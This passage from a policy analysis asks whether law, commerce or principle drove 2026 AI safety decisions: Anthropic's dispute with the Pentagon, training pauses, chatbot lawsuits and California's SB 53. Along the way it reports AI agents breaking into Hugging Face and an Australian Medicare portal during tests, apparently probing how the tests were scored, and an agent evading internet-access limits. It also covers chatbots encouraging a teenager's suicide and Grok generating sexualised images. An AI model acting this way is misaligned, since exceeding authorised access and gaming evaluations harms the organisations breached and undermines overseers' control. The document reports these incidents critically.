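The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says Anthropic was the first leading AI company to run its models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025 the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

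That autumn the Department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Department. He did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that may lawfully buy scattered records about people could have a model assemble them into a profile of every citizen. Amodei offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier.

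At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, and cut it off from the Department's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that this second threat implied the company was essential to national security, not a danger to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

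The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Department and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

### What the refusal cost

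No law prohibited Anthropic from accepting the Department's terms, and accepting them would have created little legal exposure. The dispute is therefore the clearest case of a developer's stated principle ruling out something lawful. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures, if they stood, could eliminate 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it.

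A company that is suing has reason to estimate its losses on the high side. Amodei also could not know, when he refused, whether Hegseth would carry out the threat. If he expected the full ban to cost $3 billion, and thought there was an even chance that Hegseth would impose it and an even chance that a court would then block it, the expected loss would have been $750 million, plus the military contract. In the earlier inequality, L was close to zero, so C had to outweigh nearly all of this combined loss.

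The refusal probably had commercial benefits too. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Their support suggests that the dispute made Anthropic more attractive to the researchers AI companies compete to hire. By September its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion, though that rise had many causes and nobody could have counted on it in February. But if Anthropic's leaders expected the refusal to win admirers, they needed less moral conviction to refuse.

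It is also unclear how much the refusal improved safety. Anthropic could not see what the Department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, so the restrictions protected people only if the Department honoured them.

On the day of the meeting with Hegseth, Anthropic published the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its pledge to pause, arguing that restraint by one company could backfire if its rivals carried on. It could have made the same argument about the Pentagon, which had other suppliers, but it still refused. One difference is that losing military customers would cost Anthropic part of its revenue, while a pause lasting years could leave it behind the leading developers. The decisions also differ morally, since many people think that helping to do something wrong is worse than failing to prevent it.

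OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the ban. Hegseth had ordered in January that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so OpenAI presumably accepted one. OpenAI and the Department also reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press, but he was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place. Depending on how it works and who can change it, a technical safeguard could restrain the military more than a contract clause that the supplier cannot monitor.

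OpenAI's decision fits the commercial explanation, because the company gained business from a customer its competitor had just lost. The decision would also make sense for a company that sincerely believed elected officials should decide how the military uses AI.

### The government's argument

The Department objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Voters can remove the officials who make such decisions, but not Anthropic's managers. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in the two things Anthropic had ruled out: mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

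The government also had a practical worry. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Justice Department told the court Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude, and could disable military systems during operations. Michael stated in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Soldiers under attack cannot wait for an answer. Unwanted refusals had already occurred in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem.

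These are good reasons to buy from someone else, and Anthropic had offered to make the switch easy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government but accepts that a company may decline government business. He complains that courts give too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty doesn't explain why Hegseth also tried to stop defence contractors from using Claude for work such as payroll.

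The government's later conduct also suggests that it did not consider Anthropic dangerous. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei about a revised contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April, according to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model.

The remaining disagreement is about surveillance that is lawful only because legislators have not updated the law to account for new technology. Anthropic thought a supplier should refuse to help with it. The government could reasonably answer that if the law is out of date, Congress should change it.

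### How the courts ruled

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. It won in California and lost in Washington, DC. The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, had already refused in April to suspend the ban while it considered the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

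| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the statute covers | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether the supplier needs a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
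| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority in the second ruling held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's reasons. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute covered only subversive or deceptive manipulation. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

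The courts also disagreed about what the government was punishing, which matters to any company considering a refusal. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic mainly for criticising it in public, and a company that refused the same terms quietly might have lost only its contract. Her evidence is that the Department had accepted the restrictions for two years and negotiated politely. Hegseth raised the designation only after the dispute had reached the press, and imposed it the day after Amodei's statement. The D.C. Circuit answered that the Department had tolerated years of advocacy by Anthropic on AI safety and had removed the company only when it rejected the contract term. Both motives could have contributed, and they are hard to separate on this record because Anthropic refused in public.

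Legal exposure usually gives a developer a reason to take more care. Here the government used a legal power to make a safety restriction more expensive to keep, so L in the inequality became negative. In *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Varona (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a similar concern when it asked the full court to rehear the case, saying the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

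Anthropic filed that request on 13 October. The Trump administration opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

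Anthropic might not regain the Department as a customer even if it wins in court. Michael said in June that the Department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, MeriTalk reports. A government lawyer said the Department intended to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. Lin's ruling had left the Department free to switch, since she objected to the punishment and not to the choice of supplier.

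### The pauses of July to September 2026

Accidents prompted the next of these decisions. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

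The table gives the decisions that followed and the main official inquiries. "Astra" is GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Reason the company gave | Did its framework require it? | Legal exposure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | – | – | Possible claims by Hugging Face |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal Astra work that does not meet stricter controls | It could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability | Partly: Critical models need safeguards during development | Possible claims by Hugging Face |
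| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in training aimed at deployment, and keeps its largest planned run on hold | Tighter standards after the breach | It required safeguards, but no fixed pause | Possible claims by Hugging Face |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts preparations and lifts the hold on its largest run | – | – | Possible claims by Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports halting external cyber evaluations and pausing riskier training environments for several weeks | Better alignment and security | No | Possible claims by three organisations |
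| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | – | – | – |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent had evaded limits on its internet access | Arguably: the safeguards for a Critical model had failed | Senate inquiry |
| 28 September | News that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Possibly: it required sufficient safeguards before deployment | Senate inquiry and Australian review |
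| 30 September | An official confirms that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others | – | – | – |
| 6 October | An Australian parliamentary committee questions OpenAI | – | – | – |

OpenAI's first pause is the easiest to attribute to a framework, because stopping work that lacked the new controls was a direct way to protect a model that might have Critical capability. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the later training pause and the restart. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. It gave up some weeks of training but still launched its main product within a week of the restart.

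Anthropic announced its decision in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) six months after removing its pledge to pause, so no promise required it to stop. But it gave up only several weeks in some training environments, too little to test Karnofsky's prediction about significant slowdowns.

OpenAI appears to have given up more in its September decisions. It paused training and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the end date open. Accounts of the cause differ. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Either cause would have raised both safety and legal concerns.

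OpenAI gave up a finished product, at least for a time, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company acted on its own internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). A company guided only by revenue might have explained away such a result. But customers would also hesitate to trust an agent that exceeds its instructions, and one serious accident in a customer's systems could cost OpenAI more than the delay. The net cost of shelving the model may therefore have been small, or even negative.

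The legal exposure is hard to estimate. American computer-crime law prohibits intentional unauthorised access and lets some victims sue, but it is unclear how the law applies when an AI agent breaks in without any employee intending it. California's SB 53 already required developers to report critical incidents. Neither law gave OpenAI or Anthropic a clear legal duty to stop training.

The timing of the August pauses also does not rule out fear of regulators as a motive. The pauses came before Hawley's inquiry, which Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), but Axios also reported that the Federal Trade Commission had begun its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's lawyers could have known about that investigation before the public did, and they could have expected inquiries without having received a letter.

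Safety, legal and commercial concerns all favoured some interruption after these breaches, so the pauses are weaker evidence of the companies' motives than Anthropic's refusal is. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute in February by signing a lawful contract.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI was much slower to warn one of the organisations its agents had breached. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia and obtained some data that was not public. Services Australia is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

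Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs how OpenAI reported the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company reported a "security vulnerability" by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia staff noticed the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

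Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer and its general counsel at the time of the disputed safety review, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he told the committee OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the affected organisations. He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to raise it with technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

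OpenAI delayed because it wanted more facts, and it chose that inbox because it treated the breach as a technical matter. But it knew enough by 12 August to record the breach, so it could have sent a short warning and continued investigating. Kwon accepted this, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes him as saying that the response was "not good enough" and that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

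OpenAI released Astra during those 29 days, so it had a commercial reason to avoid another embarrassing story, though the timing does not prove that it held back the news to protect the launch. It also had a legal reason to be careful. The Australian government is considering whether the breach broke the law, and a message written before anyone understood the incident could have become evidence against OpenAI.

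Still, OpenAI reported a breach that Kwon agreed Services Australia might never have discovered without the email. Australia was still considering whether to require companies to report AI-related security incidents, so a company concerned only with legal exposure would have had a strong reason to say nothing. By the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

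OpenAI also found the breach through a deliberate search of billions of training and evaluation runs. By October this work was costing more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 dedicated processors. Under the liability model, a company would be expected to search less, because knowing about a problem increases its legal exposure. But OpenAI began the review after the Hugging Face breach had made its agents' behaviour a public issue, and it needed the results to train safer models. Anthropic also searched its own records after the Hugging Face breach. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites.

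Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own "voluntary actions", and that he would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations. By then, OpenAI had begun monitoring models in training in real time during tests. In the week before the hearing, it alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours. Better monitoring explains some of the faster response, but OpenAI could have sent the Medicare warning just as quickly in August, once its staff had recorded the incident.

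## What companies changed after lawsuits and regulators' threats

Families and governments have been suing chatbot makers since 2024 over harm to children and other vulnerable users, and these cases can be used to check whether legal exposure changes what companies do. The public dates usually show whether a company made a change before or after it was sued, but it is much harder to tell whether the lawsuit caused the change. Companies are not sued at random, and a death that leads to a lawsuit tends to bring news coverage and political pressure in the same week.

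### Character.AI's limits on teenagers

Character Technologies makes Character.AI, an app in which people talk to AI characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. On 22 October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology.

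The app had been open to American users aged 13 and over. On the day Garcia sued, the company announced a notice after an hour of use, a revised disclaimer that the characters were not real people, and changes to the models that served minors. It could hardly have built all this in a day, so the lawsuit and the press coverage probably affected the timing of the announcement more than the start of the work. The company added parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

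Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots said. Judge Anne Conway rejected this argument on 21 May 2025, at an early stage of the case. She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech, although the Free Speech Center reports that she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. The law firm Winston & Strawn explains that she treated the app as a product for claims about alleged design defects, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A missing age check is therefore easier to sue over than an offensive sentence. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

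The ruling made a large award more likely, but the company waited another five months before taking its most restrictive step. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. By then more families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from seven chatbot companies, and two senators had proposed, the day before, to ban AI companions for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the change. It said minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so it could absorb the loss, but a company whose app depends on long conversations would still have had reason to avoid it.

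Garcia and the company agreed to settle in January 2026, on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app had contributed to Sewell's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. FIRE, a free-speech group that opposes the ruling, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Other judges are free to disagree with her, so the threat to other developers is real but uncertain.

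### OpenAI after the Raine suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and promised parental controls "soon". It released them on 29 September, 34 days after the suit.

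OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week after the suit, that it had begun building tools for families earlier that year. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on 4 August, offers some support for this. In that post, OpenAI introduced break reminders, announced an advisory group on mental health and admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but it did not mention teenagers or parental controls. The suit may have led OpenAI to set a deadline for a plan that had been vague.

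OpenAI's position on privacy changed more sharply. On 26 August it said it was not referring users at risk of self-harm to the police, out of respect for their privacy. Three weeks later Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, wrote that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. He published this on the day of a Senate hearing on chatbots (Business Today, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will tighten ChatGPT safety rules for teens*, 2025) and five days after the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry, so the lawsuit was only one of the pressures on him.

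The family's own demands, which the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported, provide another way to judge the response.

| What the Raines wanted | What OpenAI introduced |
|---|---|
| Mandatory age verification | A system that estimates age from behaviour and account details, from January 2026 |
| Parental consent and controls | Optional controls for parents who link their account to their child's |
| An automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm | Further training, more careful models for sensitive conversations, and alerts to linked parents |

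OpenAI moved towards each demand without fully meeting any of them. Mandatory age verification would have driven users away and required millions of adults to prove their age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) instead describes a system that estimates users' ages and asks for a selfie only from adults who want to correct a wrong estimate. The system also had a commercial use. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to allow adult content, which it could do more safely if it knew which users were children.

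### The claim that OpenAI had loosened its rules

The Raines also accuse OpenAI of weakening its safeguards before Adam died. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* on their behalf compares successive versions of OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT. The 2022 version required it to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, new instructions required it to let distressed users feel heard, direct them to crisis services and not "change or quit the conversation". A revision in February 2025 removed suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content and placed them under a heading about taking extra care.

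These texts support only part of the accusation. The lawyers claim that the 2022 instructions prohibited any discussion of suicide, but the definition they reproduce doesn't clearly cover a frightened user who confides in the model. The May 2024 text also forbade encouraging self-harm, as TIME notes. OpenAI says it had been training its models to answer such users with empathy since early 2023, so its practice may have changed before its written rules did. There is a reasonable case for that approach, because a flat refusal could leave a suicidal person feeling more alone. The lawyers' criticism of the instruction to keep talking is stronger. A model can be kind to someone and still end a conversation that has turned to suicide methods, after telling them how to reach a person who can help.

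OpenAI's February 2025 revision came less than four months after Garcia sued Character.AI over a very similar death, but this part of the rules shows no sign that the suit made OpenAI more cautious. The American companies that Thornton and colleagues surveyed often checked their own procedures after hearing of a penalty elsewhere in their industry, but Character.AI had not yet paid anything or lost a ruling.

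In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT and evaded its safeguards, and that the model had directed him to help more than 100 times, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted his conversations selectively. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said it was amazing that OpenAI would blame a boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025).

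The complaint from Edelson PC also criticises how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. Citing results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, it says GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked single questions, but only 73.5% in longer conversations like Adam's.

In early 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated *Raine* with 11 other suits against OpenAI. In that proceeding, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the families could lose their product-liability claims and have to rely more on negligence.

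### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. In late December 2025 X added a button for editing posted pictures with Grok, and users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted pictures of adults in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

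Officials acted within days. On 2 January 2026 India's government gave X 72 hours to respond, and on 5 January Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted the company. On 9 January X began letting only paying subscribers request images in public replies. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation, which can end in a fine of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced his own investigation on 14 January. That day X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

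In May 2025, 404 Media reported that Grok would put women into bikinis or lingerie when users replied to their photographs. In August, The Verge reported that xAI's video generator had produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity. The fault was known and had been covered in the news, but the product could still undress people in December. xAI imposed the broader restriction only after governments had blocked the service or opened investigations. By then the abuse was also far more widespread, and several American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, which would have hurt X's business.

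The restrictions' geographic limits are better evidence of legal motives. X also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where this is illegal. A sexualised picture does much the same harm to the person in it wherever its creator lives, so a company concerned mainly with victims would have little reason to limit the block to those places. X could reply that it respects different countries' views on free expression. Reuters reporters who later tested Grok found that it still produced sexualised pictures of them for most of their prompts, including many that said the person had not consented. By then, though, Grok's public account on X was no longer producing them in such numbers.

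### The states' suits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, and Oregon on 17 November. Texas has also sued, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. Most of the claims allege deception about ChatGPT's safety, and several states also allege public nuisance.

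These do not amount to so many independent judgments about OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Oregon's attorney general told a reporter that no particular incident in his state had prompted the suit, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). But a state does not need a bereaved family to bring a case, and it can ask for changes across the whole service. Oregon wants at least $2.035 billion. Arkansas goes well beyond child safety and asks for limits on advanced AI testing until OpenAI adds safeguards, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* describes. (California has sued separately over the Hugging Face breach.)

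OpenAI's largest change came between Florida's suit and the October group. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a separate version of ChatGPT that users receive automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. This version restricts romantic language, tells the model not to encourage emotional dependence, and extends parents' alerts to eating disorders. It also includes homework tools and launched around the start of the American school year, so OpenAI was clearly competing for students as well as protecting them. That month Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to young people, which any company with teenage users would have noticed.

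Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the October allegations may concern events before the teen version existed. The states doubt that it is safer. Oregon cites tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in which the teen version offered no crisis resource in response to 25% of more than 200 prompts that called for one. After both rounds of suits, OpenAI pointed to its existing protections and promised more without saying what they would be. It also said that policy should apply to the entire industry, which is what a company would say if it feared losing users to less careful rivals.

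### How far the timing can be trusted

| Change | Earlier legal event | Gap | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's first new protections, October 2024 | Garcia's suit | Same day | News coverage; work already under way |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, October 2025 | Conway's ruling | 161 days | More suits; federal inquiry; proposed law |
| OpenAI's parental controls, September 2025 | The Raines' suit | 34 days | Earlier work; Senate hearing; federal inquiry |
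| OpenAI's age prediction, January 2026 | The Raines' suit | 147 days | Plans for adult content |
| Grok's wider image restrictions, January 2026 | Ofcom's investigation | 2 days | Public anger; threat to app-store access |
| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Florida's suit | About two months | Competition for students; Meta's settlement |

Companies announced changes quickly, but the more demanding ones mostly took months and followed several kinds of pressure. xAI is the exception, perhaps because it only had to restrict an existing feature and two countries had already blocked it. Timing alone can't show what mattered most. A company may also announce finished work early because a lawsuit has made silence embarrassing, in which case the suit changed little beyond the date of the announcement.

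Companies sometimes responded to similar harms without a lawsuit. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, months before any family sued the company. Many users disliked the flattery, so safety and commercial interest favoured the same decision. Meta deleted its rules allowing romantic chats with children when Reuters asked about them, although no one had sued over the document. Press scrutiny can evidently be enough to prompt a change when a company can't defend what it has written, though it did not stop Grok in 2025.

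Chatbots from companies that families had not sued also had weaknesses. On the day the Raines sued, RAND researchers published a study that found room for improvement in how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude responded to questions about suicide, according to Fortune (2025). That December, Anthropic described a system that detects when a user may be at risk and displays sources of help. Anthropic may have acted out of concern for its users, or it may have learned from the lawsuits against its rivals. These motives are hard to separate by comparing companies, because all developers can see the legal risk when one of them is sued.

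### Protective and defensive changes

Companies respond to lawsuits with both protective and defensive changes. In the liability model, protective changes lower the probability or severity of the harm, while defensive changes lower victims' chance of winning a lawsuit or the amount they can collect. Many changes do both, so it helps to ask whether a measure could have altered what happened to a known victim.

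Disclaimers often fail that test. Character.AI already told users that everything its characters said was made up, and Sewell reportedly knew he was talking to a machine. A more prominent notice probably wouldn't have helped him, but it would help a company argue that it had warned its users.

Terms of use can protect a company more than its users. OpenAI's terms forbade minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and its lawyers cited that rule against the Raines, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports Oregon's allegation that until August 2026 a teenager could sign up with an email address or phone number without confirming that a parent had agreed. If so, the rule did little to protect children during those years, but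 OpenAI could still use it as a defence when one of them died.

Other clauses determine where a victim can sue, or whether a jury will hear the case. A Texas mother told the Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her into private arbitration under terms her son accepted at 15. When the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York over sexualised images of her, xAI countersued, arguing that its terms required her to sue in Texas. Companies also adopt such clauses for ordinary commercial reasons, but using them against people injured by the product does not make anyone safer.

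Parental controls can serve both safety and legal defense. An alert might have led Adam Raine's parents to intervene, if they had known about the feature and linked their account to his. OpenAI can also argue in future cases that parents had a way to protect their child. Restrictions that apply by default, such as Character.AI's ban, depend less on parents, but the company still has to identify minors correctly, and some minors may move to apps with fewer safeguards.

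The best evidence that a change protects users would be a measured reduction in harm, or at least in dangerous answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards after OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts. This suggests an improvement, but OpenAI chose the standards and did the scoring. Common Sense Media's later results for the teen version are less encouraging, though the two organizations used different tests.

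Protective changes can also create a legal risk that defensive ones do not. American courts generally bar plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove earlier negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover strict product liability, one of the claims the Raines bring. Their lawyers may therefore be able to use OpenAI's new safeguards as evidence that a safer design was already possible. OpenAI introduced the safeguards despite this risk, but waiting would also have exposed it to claims from anyone injured in the meantime.

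## Laws that make companies follow their own safety frameworks

Since January 2026, a large AI developer that ignores its own safety framework may be breaking California law as well as a promise. The company still writes the framework, but the state can fine it for not following it. This makes it harder to tell why a developer follows its framework. A developer that held back a dangerous model in 2025 because its framework required it was probably keeping a promise, but one that does the same now may be keeping the promise, obeying the law, or both.

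### What SB 53 requires

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill for the most powerful models, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 follows the recommendations of a working group that he convened afterwards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every developer of these models must publish basic information about them and report serious incidents. Only large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must have a safety framework, and the act's civil penalties apply only to them.

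The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The definition does not cover a chatbot that encourages one teenager's suicide.

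A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, protection of model weights and internal use. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, so it could apparently cover outside evaluators by explaining that it seldom uses them. The act sets no threshold and requires no particular safeguard. The company can also change its framework without anyone's consent, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

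The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover failing to follow a framework. A company that honestly misreads its framework could therefore still face a penalty for not complying, even if it avoids one for saying that it complied.

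Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, the company would keep its promise to install the safeguard only if breaking it cost more than $8 million. Even if a $1 million fine were certain, the company's other losses from breaking the promise would have to exceed $7 million. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, considers the maximum too small to deter a company like OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion. However, the act does not define what counts as a single violation, so a long breach might cost several million dollars.

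The indirect effect could be larger. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so an injured person could offer a company's breach of its framework as evidence of carelessness. In the worked example, the company would install the safeguard if such evidence gave victims a better than even chance of winning.

SB 53 also covers some conduct that customers cannot see. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they do of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public has no right to see these summaries, which will contain little if the company does few assessments.

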